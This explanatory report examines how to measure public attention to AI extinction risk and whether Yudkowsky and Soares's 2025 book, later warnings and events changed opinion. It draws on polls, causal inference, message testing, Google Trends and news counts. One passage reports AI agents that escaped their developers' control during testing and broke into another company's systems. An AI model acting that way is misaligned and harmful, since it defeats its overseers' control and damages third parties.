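# Measuring public attention to AI risk, and telling whether a book or campaign moved opinion

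## What it means for a book or campaign to move opinion

Extinction risk from AI is the possibility that advanced AI kills all or nearly all people. For several years, advocates who take this risk seriously have tried to warn the public through books, open letters, podcasts, videos and public resignations from AI companies. It is fairly easy to count who bought or watched these things, but much harder to tell whether they changed anyone's mind, because opinion about AI also responds to new products, news stories and people's own experience of the technology.

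One of the most prominent of these attempts is the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2025), which Little, Brown and Company published on 16 September 2025. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that an artificial superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, would develop goals that conflict with ours and would prevail, so that if anyone builds one with anything like current techniques, everyone on Earth will die. Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that concentrated on technical research until about 2022 and has since focused on warning about AI's dangers. Nate Soares is its president. According to the blog Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review*, they propose a treaty under which the leading countries would ban further AI progress, inspect every large collection of AI chips, outlaw research that makes training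 cheaper, and enforce these rules against rogue states, with military strikes as a last resort. They ask officials to signal that they are open to such a treaty, and everyone else to talk about the danger, protest and vote.

Months before publication, Soares wrote in *Eliezer and I wrote a book* that the aim was to bring the conversation into the mainstream. He quoted a colleague who thought that too few people know of the danger and that some of those who do are afraid of looking silly if they speak. These obstacles call for different evidence. If the book made more people aware of the danger, more members of the public would bring up AI when pollsters ask them about threats to humanity. If it made people who already agree less afraid to speak, politicians, scientists and journalists would say more in public, perhaps with no change in the polls.

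### From reach to policy

A campaign that ends in a new law usually has to achieve several other things first. The table lists them in order, with the evidence relevant to each.

| Link | Meaning | Usual measures |
|---|---|---|
| Reach | How many people the message got in front of | Audience figures, times a platform displayed a post or video |
| Attention | What people do that shows they noticed | Searches, posts, watch time, purchases, news reports |
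| Awareness | Whether a person brings up AI unprompted when asked about dangers to humanity | Open-ended survey questions |
| Concern | How worried a person says they are when a question names the danger | Survey questions with a scale, such as "very" to "not at all" |
| Priority | How high a person ranks the issue against other issues | Survey questions about the most important issues |
| Action | What people do about the issue | Letters to representatives, donations, protests, votes, changes of career |
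| Policy | What governments adopt | Laws, regulations, treaties |

Professional evaluators use a similar sequence. The British Government Communication Service's *GCS Evaluation Cycle*, guidance for officials who run public campaigns, moves from "outputs" (reach) to "outtakes" (what the audience thinks, feels or intends), then to "outcomes" (what the audience does) and "impact" on policy goals. It groups unprompted awareness, attitudes and intentions under outtakes. For AI risk, that stage needs to be split up, because people can be very concerned about the risk and still give it very low priority.

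People can be concerned about AI and still rank other issues higher. Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a national poll released on 30 September 2026, found that 73% of American adults were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. A month later, just before the congressional elections, EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026) reported an AP-NORC survey in which the economy and living costs ranked well ahead of AI among voters' concerns.

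The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) describes a survey of 3,008 registered voters conducted between 29 May and 3 June 2026. Some 27% thought AI was likely to drive humanity extinct, but only 6% of all voters put AI among their top two issues. Since 25% of all voters held the first view without ranking AI that highly, only about 2% did both. That is roughly 7% of the people who expect extinction, hardly more than the 6% among voters in general, and some of them may have chosen AI because of jobs or electricity bills. On these figures, a campaign could persuade millions more people that extinction is likely and still leave AI about where it was in voters' rankings.

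The chain can also break much earlier, when people remember a message but don't change their beliefs. Between September 1999 and June 2004, the US government's National Youth Anti-Drug Media Campaign reached most of the country's teenagers. According to the National Institute on Drug Abuse (NIDA), 77% of young people recalled at least one message a week, recall of the television advertisements doubled over the period, and the audience generally liked them. Hornik, Jacobsohn and colleagues (2008) surveyed nationally representative groups of young people at home in four rounds, with 8,117 respondents in the first and 5,126 in the last, and asked about marijuana use and related beliefs. Despite the high recall, most of their analyses showed no effect. In one round, young people who had seen more of the advertising had weaker intentions to avoid marijuana.

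The links do not always follow in order or involve the same people. Years before the book, Yudkowsky wrote a long piece of Harry Potter fan fiction that found hundreds of thousands of readers. Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, still meets MIT students who work on AI safety and admit in private that the story was the reason. This is one blogger's impression, but if it is right, the story led a small group of readers to act, and no national poll would have registered the effect. Something similar could happen with legislators. In its year-end fundraising appeal, MIRI (2025) reported that several members of Congress had said the book influenced their thinking, but conceded that it "remains to be seen" how far this turns into action. MIRI had reason to pass on such remarks because it was asking for donations, though the same appeal says that media coverage was never the end goal.

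Yudkowsky and Soares have made success at the last stage of the chain, policy change, unusually easy to recognise. MIRI's *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which came out with the book, would forbid any training run that uses more than 10²⁴ floating-point operations, the arithmetic steps researchers count to measure a run's size. Governments would also have to place any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, about $500,000 worth of hardware in 2025, in facilities open to a new international agency. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of a later version has the same limit on training. A law that makes AI companies publish safety plans would be a policy result, and possibly a valuable one, but it would fall far short of what Yudkowsky and Soares want.

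### With the campaign and without it

Each measure in the table describes conditions at one moment. None of them alone gives the effect of a campaign, which is the outcome with the campaign minus the outcome without it.

The statistician Paul Holland put this in a form that fits a book as well as a medical trial. Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, built on earlier work by Donald Rubin. Take one person, *u*, and one survey question. Let Y_t(u) be the answer that person would give after exposure to the book, and Y_c(u) the answer the same person would give at the same date without it. The effect of the book on that person is

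Y_t(u) − Y_c(u).

If someone read the book in October 2025, a pollster can record their opinion that November, but not the opinion they would have held had they never come across it. Holland called this the Fundamental Problem of Causal Inference, and neither a bigger sample nor a better question solves it.

For a whole population the effect is an average. If a worried person counts as 1 and an unworried person as 0, the average answer is simply the share of people who are worried, and the effect becomes

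E(Y_t) − E(Y_c),

the share worried in a country that has the book minus the share worried in the same country, at the same date, without it. The average can hide movement in both directions. A book that alarms 5% of people who would otherwise have stayed calm, and puts off 4% who would otherwise have worried, has a net effect of one point.

Holland also stressed that an effect is always relative to some alternative, and with advocacy the alternative is easy to leave vague. "Without the book" might mean that Yudkowsky and Soares wrote nothing, or that MIRI put the same year of work into videos. A historian of public opinion would want the first comparison, while a donor deciding what to fund next probably needs the second.

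There are two general ways around the problem, and both depend on assumptions that nobody can fully test. One is to assume that the thing under study would have stayed the same if nothing had been done, so that a measurement from before can stand in for the missing one. This is how people know that a switch works a light. But, as Holland pointed out, if the light had already been flicking on and off by itself, flicking the switch once would prove very little. The other way is to compare people who were exposed with people who were not, and estimate the average effect from the difference between them.

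Campaign evaluators often rely on the first method without defending the assumption. The Government Communication Service illustrates its guidance with an invented campaign for home insulation grants, in which awareness rises from 38% to 65% and applications rise from 40,000 to 60,100. The Service concludes that the campaign met its objectives. Elsewhere in the guidance, it tells officials to establish a baseline for what would happen without a campaign and suggests ways to track other influences, but the example includes no such baseline. A cold winter or a jump in gas prices might have produced many of the same applications.

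### A worked example

Suppose that 40% of adults say AI extinction worries them in the month before a book comes out, and 46% say so six months later. The figure has risen six points over the period. If it would have reached 45% without the book, the book's effect is one point (46 − 45).

The 45% is the *counterfactual*, what would have happened without the book or campaign. In real life nobody knows this number, and most of the dispute about whether a campaign worked is about what the number was.

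Concern might have risen by five points even without the book. Suppose it had been climbing by half a point a month for a year before publication. That *existing trend*, a change already under way before the campaign began, would add three points over the next six months if it continued. The other two points might come from an alarming accident with an AI system that filled the news the same autumn. The accident is a *confounder*, something else that happened at the same time and could explain the change. Researchers can often spot a trend if they have enough earlier polls, although they still have to assume that it would have continued. It is harder to separate the effect of a confounder from that of the book, because the polls taken before and after publication were also taken before and after the accident.

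Robert Hornik, who led the study of the anti-drug advertisements, faced the same difficulty when reports indicated that marijuana use was falling. In ABC News' *Study*, he said that the decline "could be due to lots of influences, not just the campaign."

A book or campaign can also have an effect even if opinion doesn't change. If concern stays at 40% when it would otherwise have dropped to 37%, the book has had an effect of three points, but a before-and-after comparison shows no change. A true effect of one point would be very hard to detect in any case, because in a poll of 1,000 people, chance alone can easily push a figure near 46% about three points too high or too low.

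Ideally, researchers would have a *control group* of comparable people who did not receive the message and were measured in the same way. For example, the rise from 40% to 46% might have taken place in a town where every household was sent the book, while concern in a similar town that never received it rose from 40% to 45%. The trend and the accident affected both towns, so subtracting the second rise from the first removes their effects and leaves one percentage point attributable to the book.

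Comparing people who received a message with people who didn't shows its effect only if the two groups were otherwise similar. People who buy a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* were probably more worried about AI than their neighbours before they opened it, so a gap between readers and non-readers is weak evidence that the book had any effect. The most reliable solution is to choose at random who gets the message. That is feasible for a short video in an online experiment, but nearly impossible for a nationwide book launch with interviews, reviews and arguments on social media. The anti-drug campaign was an extreme case because three in four young people recalled a message every week, which left few unexposed people for comparison.

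Ready-made comparisons can also mislead. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* put concern among American liberals at 42% in 2023 and 61% in September 2026, while concern among conservatives went from 45% to 44%. Conservatives can't serve as a control group for measuring the advocates' effect, because they could read the same letters and watch the same videos. So their steady figure doesn't show what liberals would have thought without the advocates' warnings. The warnings may have persuaded only liberals, or liberals may have moved mostly because of party politics or a growing dislike of technology companies.

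### The main efforts since 2023

Several of the best-known warnings came close together. The book and the videos both came out in 2025, so either could confound an estimate of the other's effect on opinion.

- **March 2023:** an open letter calls on AI laboratories to pause the training of their most powerful systems for six months.
- **May 2023:** a one-sentence public statement names extinction from AI as a risk that deserves global priority. Yudkowsky and Soares are among the signatories.
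- **2025:** online videos bring the case for AI risk to a general audience.
- **16 September 2025:** *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* goes on sale.
- **September 2026:** the researcher Jacob Coxon resigns from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, and warns publicly that AI could cause human extinction.

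## Four views of what has moved opinion on AI risk

People who closely follow the warnings about AI risk disagree about what the warnings have achieved. Some credit the advocates with making extinction a normal subject of conversation. Others think chatbots, worries about jobs and accidents with AI systems caused most of the change in opinion. A third group thinks warnings about extinction change what people tell pollsters and little else. A fourth, which includes several advocates, thinks nobody has the data to decide. Some people hold parts of more than one view.

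### Advocacy worked

In December 2025, three months after the book came out, MIRI wrote that it was still "early to confidently assess the book's impact" but that it saw promising signs. News reports about the AI industry now routinely mentioned the possibility of a rogue superintelligence. MIRI's staff found that friends and strangers knew more about the issue and took it more seriously, and had the impression that people were more receptive once they heard about it from sources they trusted. Their conversations with policymakers felt more productive than a year earlier. Journalists were divided over the book, and some dismissed it altogether. MIRI spent far more producing and promoting the book than it earned from it, but had published it to raise an alarm and never expected a profit.

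A book could change public debate even if few people read it. Astral Codex Ten mentions a theory that a book mainly serves to set off a burst of media coverage, after which the public remembers about a paragraph of its text. The title *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* is short enough to remember in full. Yudkowsky accepted before publication that it might put some people off. "Someone, at some point, just has to say what's actually happening," he told Albergotti (2025) in *Researchers give doomsday warning about building AI too fast*.

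A few months before the launch, Soares (2025) argued in *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* that bluntness should work because listeners are very good at noticing a speaker's embarrassment. In his view, people tend to treat extinction as a shameful thing to believe in when experts mention it that way, and are more likely to take it seriously when experts treat it as an obvious and serious threat.

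Soares describes a dinner with an elected official at which he urged the other guests to speak their minds. The boldest claim any of them made was that future AIs might help Iranians work out how to make nuclear material. The official replied that superintelligence wiping out humanity was a much bigger worry, and that it could start in as little as three years. Soares thinks the experts were hiding a belief that the politician already held. The book might then move opinion by shifting the *Overton window*, the range of opinions people feel able to voice without seeming extreme.

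He saw the response to advance copies as evidence for this, but described how selective that evidence was. Cold emails to celebrities got few replies, and most elected officials and people working in AI declined to comment. National security professionals were much more forthcoming. Soares recalled that the authors approached only seven, of whom five praised the book strongly, one gave a qualified statement and one had no time. Almost everyone they reached through distant personal connections, such as the economist Ben Bernanke and the geneticist George Church, thought the issue was important, and most endorsed the book.

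Soares also thinks softer messages do harm. He cites SB 1047, a California bill that, in his summary, more or less required AI companies to file annual safety reports. He had advised its drafters to say openly that AI could cause extinction and to ask for tougher rules. The legislature weakened the bill and passed it, and the governor vetoed it. Soares believes politicians mistook it for ordinary regulation of a young industry. He considers the mistake reasonable, because people who really expected everyone to die would probably have asked for more than annual reports.

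One reader objected that speakers who treat a disputed belief as obvious will annoy anyone who doesn't share it yet. Soares agreed that speakers should take account of what their listeners believe. He used "courage" to mean naming the main danger plainly, which a speaker can do while being polite and admitting doubt.

The campaign groups AIGSI and AISGF also report success. Their donation appeal, *Preventing AI from killing everyone*, says of their efforts to build public awareness and institutional support: "It's working; we should do more of it." There is also a little survey evidence. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) asked 89 people the same questions before and after a discussion of the book at Harvard, though the respondents had chosen to attend.

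### Products and events did the work

When Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, his post spread far more widely than earlier warnings from people leaving AI companies. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) points out that more senior people had already said much the same. Geoffrey Hinton, later a Nobel laureate, left Google in May 2023 to speak freely about the danger. Jan Leike left OpenAI a year later with a complaint almost identical to Coxon's. If similar warnings get very different responses, the circumstances probably explain why.

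When Hinton gave his warning in May 2023, ChatGPT was about five months old and the public mostly found AI astonishing, so his warning had to succeed on its own merits. By the time Coxon posted, large majorities of Americans opposed having a data centre built near them, and his warning could draw on a good deal of existing anger. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), AI companies were worried about the public's dislike of AI before Anthropic's insiders spoke out.

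This hostility also predated the book. Astral Codex Ten's review, published before the launch, said that more than two-thirds of Americans with an opinion on AI were against it, for different reasons: it would take jobs, replace art with rubbish, help students cheat, enrich billionaires or use up the water. People can hold any of these opinions without having heard about extinction risk.

AI systems then began to misbehave in ways that made the news. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI reported that some of its AI agents had escaped its control during testing and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar incidents. Futrelle (2026), in *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers*, cited these incidents as the reason to be afraid and to regulate aggressively. Yudkowsky and Soares gave them a large place in their review of the year after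 their book's publication, which also covered the spread of coding agents and an Anthropic model with the hacking ability of a nation state. All of this would presumably have happened without their book.

Several commentators thought that earlier warnings had failed to reach the public. Newton (2026) wrote in *The AI safety vibe shift* that the mainstream had largely dismissed existential risk as a fantasy despite years of ominous talk. Fortune (2026) described Coxon's message as perhaps the first AI warning to reach the mainstream. If so, neither the book nor the videos of 2025 had reached it.

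Using AI products can also reduce alarm. The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?*, a podcast episode with guest Soares, starts from the premise that people lost interest in extinction once they began using AI for work, school and children's parties. A campaign might therefore have been offsetting a drop in concern caused by everyday use.

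Lichtenberg suggests another explanation that depends more on luck. Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein use the term *availability cascade* for when a claim seems more and more plausible because people keep hearing it. Chance timing, or a few influential accounts sharing a post early, may be enough to start one. This can happen whether the claim is true or false, so we can't tell from the size of the response whether Coxon's warning was more credible than Hinton's.

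The effects of advocacy and events could also depend on each other. Astral Codex Ten compares the hostile American public to a supersaturated solution, a liquid with so much dissolved in it that adding a single crystal can make it solidify, and wonders whether the right book could be that crystal. Suppose concern rises by ten points when there is both widespread hostility and a well-timed book, but doesn't rise at all if either is missing. The whole rise would then depend on each of them, so it would make no sense to ask what share each had caused.

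### Extinction warnings win agreement but not action

Many people tell pollsters that AI might destroy humanity and then carry on as before. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026), a post on a pseudonymous blog, lists what one might expect if this belief were a conviction: petitions with tens of millions of signatures, boycotts, constant pressure on Congress and a bloc of single-issue voters. In February 2026, about 300 people marched through London. The campaign group PauseAI called the march the largest protest ever held specifically about AI safety, and its British director said that each of the group's protests was bigger than the last. SmarterArticles found that Coxon's resignation had raised belief in the danger but not changed behaviour.

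Wennerberg (2026), in *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?*, describes asking at a book talk why extinction campaigners and data centre protesters seem so disconnected, and the audience laughing. Wennerberg blames some of the problem on delivery, because one AI researcher gives the odds of human extinction like a fun fact and another buries them under qualifications. Soares might well agree, but other critics think the subject itself is the obstacle, however well the speaker presents it.

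*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, November 2025) makes the most detailed case for that position. Philip Trippenbach and Isabella Scala work at the Seismic Foundation, a nonprofit founded in 2025 that uses media to create urgency about AI risks. Jai Bhambra works at Blue State, a campaign agency, and Rowan Emslie at the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank. All four accept that AI could cause human extinction and want policies to prevent it, so they share the campaigners' goal and criticise only their methods. They also have an interest in the answer, because the Seismic Foundation runs campaigns aimed at groups it considers close to taking civic action on AI. Its report *On the Razor's Edge* (2025), published four months earlier, identified five such groups.

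#### Why extinction is a hard message

Trippenbach and colleagues name three psychological barriers:

- **Avoidance of death.** People avoid reminders of their own mortality. When they can't, they become defensive and hold on more tightly to what they already believe, according to an account that psychologists call terror management theory. A title like *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* may catch people's attention, but most of them will then dismiss it.
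- **Exponential growth bias.** Even well-educated people underestimate how fast exponential growth proceeds. A story about an AI that improves itself at an accelerating rate therefore feels unrealistic.
- **The self-reference effect.** People engage with and remember information better when it relates to their own lives. Nobody has lived through an AI takeover, and most people know the idea only from films such as *The Terminator*.

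*The Day After*, a 1983 film about nuclear war, is an apparent exception. Trippenbach and colleagues count it among the productions that mobilised the public, although it too was about a threat to civilisation. They point out that audiences in 1983 had seen pictures of Hiroshima, and that millions still remembered the bombed cities of the Second World War. They also expect an objection from AI safety advocates, many of whom took up the cause because of warnings about extinction. They suggest that such people are unusual in being able to think about death and still act.

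They cite various polls in which concern about losing control of AI had held steady at around 60% despite three years of prominent warnings. Google searches for "AI extinction" peaked with the one-sentence statement of May 2023 and otherwise stayed very low. Searches for "AI regulation" were close to zero until August 2025, when the news covered the suicide of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who had confided in a chatbot. That timing also supports the view that events move opinion. The search data stop in September 2025, the month the book came out, so they can't show what effect the book had.

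#### What people worry about instead

In June 2025, the foundation surveyed about 2,000 people in each of five countries: the United States, the United Kingdom, France, Germany and Poland. Respondents ranked AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment as a problem. Only 31% were confident that AI would benefit humanity. Asked about particular harms, 60% were concerned about AI's effect on relationships and 57% about its effect on jobs. Among parents, 69% worried about a child developing a romantic relationship with an AI. Women and people on lower incomes were more worried than average about AI's negative effects.

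Trippenbach and colleagues conclude that most people see AI as part of a wider set of changes that make life more pressured and less secure, rather than as a separate problem. They also find that people who already feel the system works against them are the most suspicious of AI.

The researchers also looked for groups that a campaign might mobilise. They asked respondents to place themselves between two opposed statements on each of fifteen scales, then condensed the answers into a smaller number of uncorrelated scores. A *Gaussian mixture model* sorted people by these scores. It treats the population as a blend of overlapping clusters:

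p(x) = π₁N₁(x) + π₂N₂(x) + … + π₂₀N₂₀(x).

Here x is one person's set of scores, each N is a bell-shaped distribution describing one cluster, and each π is that cluster's share of the population. The researchers assigned each person to their most probable cluster. From the twenty clusters, they picked five whose members were more worried about AI, or felt their jobs were more exposed to it, and were also more inclined to civic action. The paper focuses on two of these five.

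| | Tech-Positive Urbanites | World Guardians |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated number in the five countries | 20.2 million | 31.2 million |
| Who they are | Educated, politically active, often in mid-level technical or office jobs | Wealthier, somewhat older, socially progressive |
| Relation to AI | Keen users who trust it more than most people do | Distrustful of AI developers; 60% want more regulation |
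| Main worries | Their own jobs and finances | Future generations, AI in warfare and politics |
| Civic habits | Join protests much more often than average | Vote regularly and sign petitions |

#### The message test

On 20 and 21 October 2025, about a month after the book's publication, Trippenbach and colleagues compared eighteen messages they had written, three on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. A sample of 1,063 Americans answered fifteen questions each. Each question showed four of the messages at random, so each person saw each message between three and four times on average. Respondents chose the messages that would make them most and least likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative. This method, called *maximum difference scaling* or MaxDiff, forces people to choose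 between messages, whereas on an ordinary rating scale they can call everything important.

Messages about jobs scored highest. Messages about children also did well and were the most consistent, while those about existential risk came last overall. The paper's summary describes existential risk as the weakest theme "across all demographics", but in the detailed results people aged 18 to 24 ranked it fourth out of six, and some other groups ranked it second from last.

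A MaxDiff score is relative, so one theme has to come last even if all six would move people. Respondents were also predicting their own behaviour, and each theme had only three messages, a small sample of what anyone might say about it. A single message about an AI therapist sharply lowered the average for mental health. Without it, the theme would have scored about zero, because people chose the other two messages as best and worst almost equally often. In the focus groups, people cared deeply about jobs, the winning theme, but rarely saw them as a political matter and often thought it was up to them to retrain.

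#### From everyday harms to extinction

Trippenbach and colleagues want campaigns to start with harms that people already recognise and use the public pressure to win broader rules. Public anger about chatbots and suicide, for instance, might lead to compulsory safety tests before a model's release, independent audits, legal liability and protection for whistleblowers. The same rules could later help against catastrophic risks. They base this approach on environmental policy, which grew out of separate worries about air quality, wildlife and energy.

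They acknowledge that this may not happen. Governments might stop at age limits for chatbots, which would calm the public without making advanced AI safer, or the industry might portray the campaign as a moral panic. They also admit to having no experimental evidence that their three psychological barriers apply when the subject is AI.

#### The campaigners' reply

MIRI had answered this line of argument before the paper appeared. In *Isn't it smarter to avoid talking about extinction?*, part of the book's online supplement, Soares gives four reasons for speaking about extinction directly. First, people notice when a speaker is arguing about something he considers secondary, and conclude that he is confused or dishonest. Second, the indirect approach is probably unnecessary, since officials respond better to frank conversations about superintelligence than to talk of deepfakes. Third, measures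 against lesser harms will not stop anyone from building a superintelligence. Fourth, there may be no time to lead people gradually from familiar problems to the risk of extinction.

The honesty argument applies only partly to Trippenbach and colleagues, because a campaigner who is worried about children and chatbots can say so without pretending. Soares also accepts that job loss and similar problems are real issues. The disagreement about policy is more fundamental. Audits and liability rules look like good foundations to someone who wants AI companies to be more careful, but they would fall far short of MIRI's treaty.

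### Nobody can tell yet

Soares has described how hard it is to learn from a single political defeat. A friend who helped draft SB 1047 thought it had failed because it was slightly too controversial, and that a weaker bill might have become law. Soares thought it had failed because it was too timid. Both could explain the veto by what they already believed, and Soares conceded that the evidence "didn't actually discriminate between our views."

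An interviewer asked Vice President J.D. Vance whether the US government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he didn't know, because China might not pause. Some of Soares's friends took this as a sign that Vance was set on racing, while Soares was encouraged that he was engaging with the real issue. The book's endorsements slightly shifted the opinion of the friend who worked on SB 1047. The friend pointed out that blunt speech that works in 2025 might not have worked in 2023.

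Advocates have continued to spend money without settling these questions. MIRI said in its appeal that it was too early to judge the book, and that it needed someone to measure which communications and arguments were effective. Its median budget for 2026 included $3.2 million for outreach. 80,000 Hours, a careers nonprofit that makes videos about AI risk, has expressed doubts about how much its videos achieve.

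In November 2026, MIRI launched an advertising campaign about extinction, with plans for a film in cinemas and outdoor advertisements in New York. In *rcc's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, rcc (2026) doubted that the campaign would persuade anyone new to the subject. rcc wrote that the film makes viewers feel that extinction would be bad, which they already believe, but never defines superintelligence or explains why AI might cause extinction. Another reader thought the advertisement was fine because plenty of people already distrust AI companies. Neither cited measurements of how viewers had responded.

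Trippenbach and colleagues are confident that extinction is the wrong theme, but they describe their own search data as illustrative. They ask for three kinds of missing evidence: controlled experiments that show people different messages and record what they think and do afterwards, surveys that follow public opinion over a longer period, and figures on campaign groups' membership and the donations they receive.

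### Where the views part

Most of the disagreement comes down to five questions.

- **Was the attention real?** Large numbers of views, searches and sales could come from people who are new to the subject, or from the same followers returning to it. If a post spread mainly because it was already spreading, its audience may have forgotten it within a week.
- **Did the polls move at the right time?** If the book changed public opinion, awareness or concern should have risen faster after 16 September 2025 than before. If the accidents mattered more, the larger rise should have come in the summer of 2026. Trippenbach and colleagues could accept a rise in concern at either time, as long as people still gave AI low priority and did little about it.
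- **How persuasive is a message, and for how long?** A survey taken as people leave a talk can detect an immediate change of mind. It can't show whether they will think the same a month later, when they have gone back to using a chatbot at work.
- **What would have happened anyway?** The case for products and events depends on the claim that concern would have risen without the advocates. The advocates can answer that, without them, people would have interpreted the same accidents as ordinary software failures.
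- **Is the mass public the right audience?** Trippenbach and colleagues think governments will not stand up to the industry unless AI becomes an important issue for voters. Soares also wants the public on his side, but his argument about courage could succeed with a few hundred officials, scientists and journalists who begin to say in public what they already say in private.

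## Whether search, news and social-media counts show attention to AI risk

The premise of the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy podcast is that people stopped talking about extinction after the warnings of 2023. Researchers should be able to check this claim about attention by counting searches, news articles, page views and posts, which record what people did rather than what they told a pollster. But each count leaves out a lot of people and can rise or fall for reasons unrelated to public interest.

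The answer also depends on whether we count articles about AI risk or measure their share of all AI coverage. Suppose newspapers publish 1,000 articles about AI in one year, including 50 about extinction, and 4,000 the next year, including 100 about extinction. Coverage of extinction has doubled, but its share of AI coverage has fallen from 5% to 2.5%. Someone who follows AI news closely could reasonably feel that the subject had faded, while an ordinary reader came across it twice as often.

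### Google searches

Google Trends, a free website, is the usual source of search data, but it doesn't give the number of searches. According to Google, it takes a sample of searches and divides those for a given term by all searches in the same place and period. The Google News Initiative explains the next step: Trends divides each point on the graph by the highest one, so that the peak is always 100. For month *t*,

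score(t) = 100 × [n(t) / N(t)] ÷ (the largest value of n/N on the graph),

where n(t) is the number of sampled searches for the term and N(t) is the number of sampled searches for anything at all.

The table applies this to invented figures for "AI extinction".

| Month | Searches for the term | All searches | Share | Score, graph ending in February | Score, graph ending in March | Score with "ChatGPT" added |
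|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | 200,000 | 1.0 billion | 0.020% | 100 | 33 | 1 |
| February | 240,000 | 1.6 billion | 0.015% | 75 | 25 | 1 |
| March | 900,000 | 1.5 billion | 0.060% | – | 100 | 3 |

In February, searches for the term rise by 20%, but the score falls from 100 to 75 because searches for everything else grow faster. The spike in March then cuts January's score to 33, although the number of searches in January hasn't changed. The last column shows scores relative to "ChatGPT", assuming it peaked at 2% of all searches. January and February both round to 1, which hides the fall between them. People could therefore choose an accurate graph of the same searches to show either a surge or a flat line.

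A programming interface that Google (2025) announced in July 2025 solves part of this problem. The website rescales the data at every request and compares only five terms at a time. The interface keeps one scale across requests, so researchers can join data from different periods and compare dozens of terms. It still gives no absolute numbers and goes back only about five years, and Google has offered early access only to testers who apply. Researchers can also build a common scale themselves. To study false claims about 5G, *Can online attention signals help fact-checkers fact-check?* (2021) measured searches in Brazil and Canada relative to searches for the word "Google", and used the 2019 average as the baseline for 2020.

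Interest in phrases about extinction is especially hard to measure because few people search for them. Google Trends shows rare terms as 0, so a zero doesn't mean that nobody searched. Google also adds random noise to protect privacy, and warns that for rare terms this noise can produce one-off spikes without any real searches. A small rise for "AI extinction" in the week of a book launch might therefore be only noise.

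Results also depend on the search words chosen. In another guide, Google recommends searching for a "topic", which includes spelling variants, other languages and alternative names, rather than a literal "term". Ambiguous words can swamp a series with unrelated searches. *LLMs Perform Poorly at Concept Extraction in Cyber-security Research Literature* (2023) found this with "attention" and "transformer model", which are technical terms in AI but have other meanings elsewhere. "Doom", a common word in arguments about AI risk, is also the name of a video game. The full title of Yudkowsky and Soares's book is unambiguous, but most people who search for it will already have heard of the book.

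Google Trends removes repeated searches by the same person over a short period, which makes it harder for a few enthusiasts to inflate the score. It can't show why people searched. Someone who looks up "AI extinction" may be worried, dismissive or researching an essay, and Google warns users not to treat the data as a poll. People also now ask chatbots many of their questions. If those who wonder about AI's dangers switch to chatbots sooner than everyone else, searches on the subject could fall even as interest in it grows.

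Some evidence suggests that searches track opinion on other subjects. *Strong Regularities in Growth and Decline of Popularity of Social Media Services* (2014) cites a comparison by Mellon, who found that searches followed Gallup's survey results well on political and economic issues. The evidence for AI is much weaker. *Coupled-NeuralHP* (2026) combined American searches for 20 AI-related terms into an index and compared it with the Pew Research Center's survey question on whether people had heard a lot about AI. The correlation was 0.57, but it was based on only three points in time. Two unrelated series of that length would show a correlation at least as strong, positive or negative, about 60% of the time.

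### News articles

GDELT, which monitors online news around the world, and Media Cloud, an open platform for studying the news, let researchers search the text of huge numbers of articles. The researcher picks outlets and keywords, counts the matching articles in each period and, ideally, divides by the total number of articles those outlets published in that period.

Reprints can distort counts of news articles. If 150 local sites carry the same agency story about Coxon's resignation, a database may count 150 articles, while an investigation that took one newspaper months counts as one. Including every copy is useful for estimating how many readers the story could have reached. To judge whether editors became more interested in AI risk, researchers should count the story once.

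The list of outlets in a news database can also change. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025) found that the share of articles about each kind of AI risk, except privacy and security, varied between countries. If a database adds many outlets from a country whose press writes more about some risk, coverage of that risk will appear to rise even if no outlet has changed what it publishes. Outlets within one country can differ just as much. In the articles that *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (2024) collected, about 1% of Fox News's coverage came from the first six months, before most of the growth that followed ChatGPT's launch, while Buzzfeed's coverage was about three times higher after the launch than before.

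The largest rise in recent figures comes from a single newspaper, and using only one source avoids both of these problems. In *Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?*, Shen (2026) searched 387,051 *Wall Street Journal* articles from 2016 to 2025 for any that contained at least one of 33 AI terms and at least one of 139 risk words, such as "danger", "fear" and "crisis". Shen counted "AI" only in capitals, to avoid the surname Ai, and left out "LLM" because it can also mean a law degree. The search found 7,787 articles. Their share of the newspaper's articles rose from 0.31% in 2016 to 7.70% in 2025, most sharply after 2022.

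The share of articles containing both an AI word and a risk word rose 25-fold, from 0.31% to 7.70%, but the two words need not be related. A business newspaper writes about risk constantly. Suppose 40% of its articles contained a risk word whatever their subject, and articles mentioning AI grew from about 0.8% of the paper to about 19%. The combined share would then rise from 0.31% to 7.7% even if no journalist ever described AI as risky. Shen found some articles that contained both words without really discussing harm from AI. A statistical model had sorted the articles into 18 topics, and Shen read the 20 most typical articles of each. Shen dropped four topics in which three or fewer of the 20 really discussed such harm, and kept the other 14, for which five were enough. The 25-fold rise was measured before this check, so it is better evidence that AI became a major subject than that journalists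 became more worried about it.

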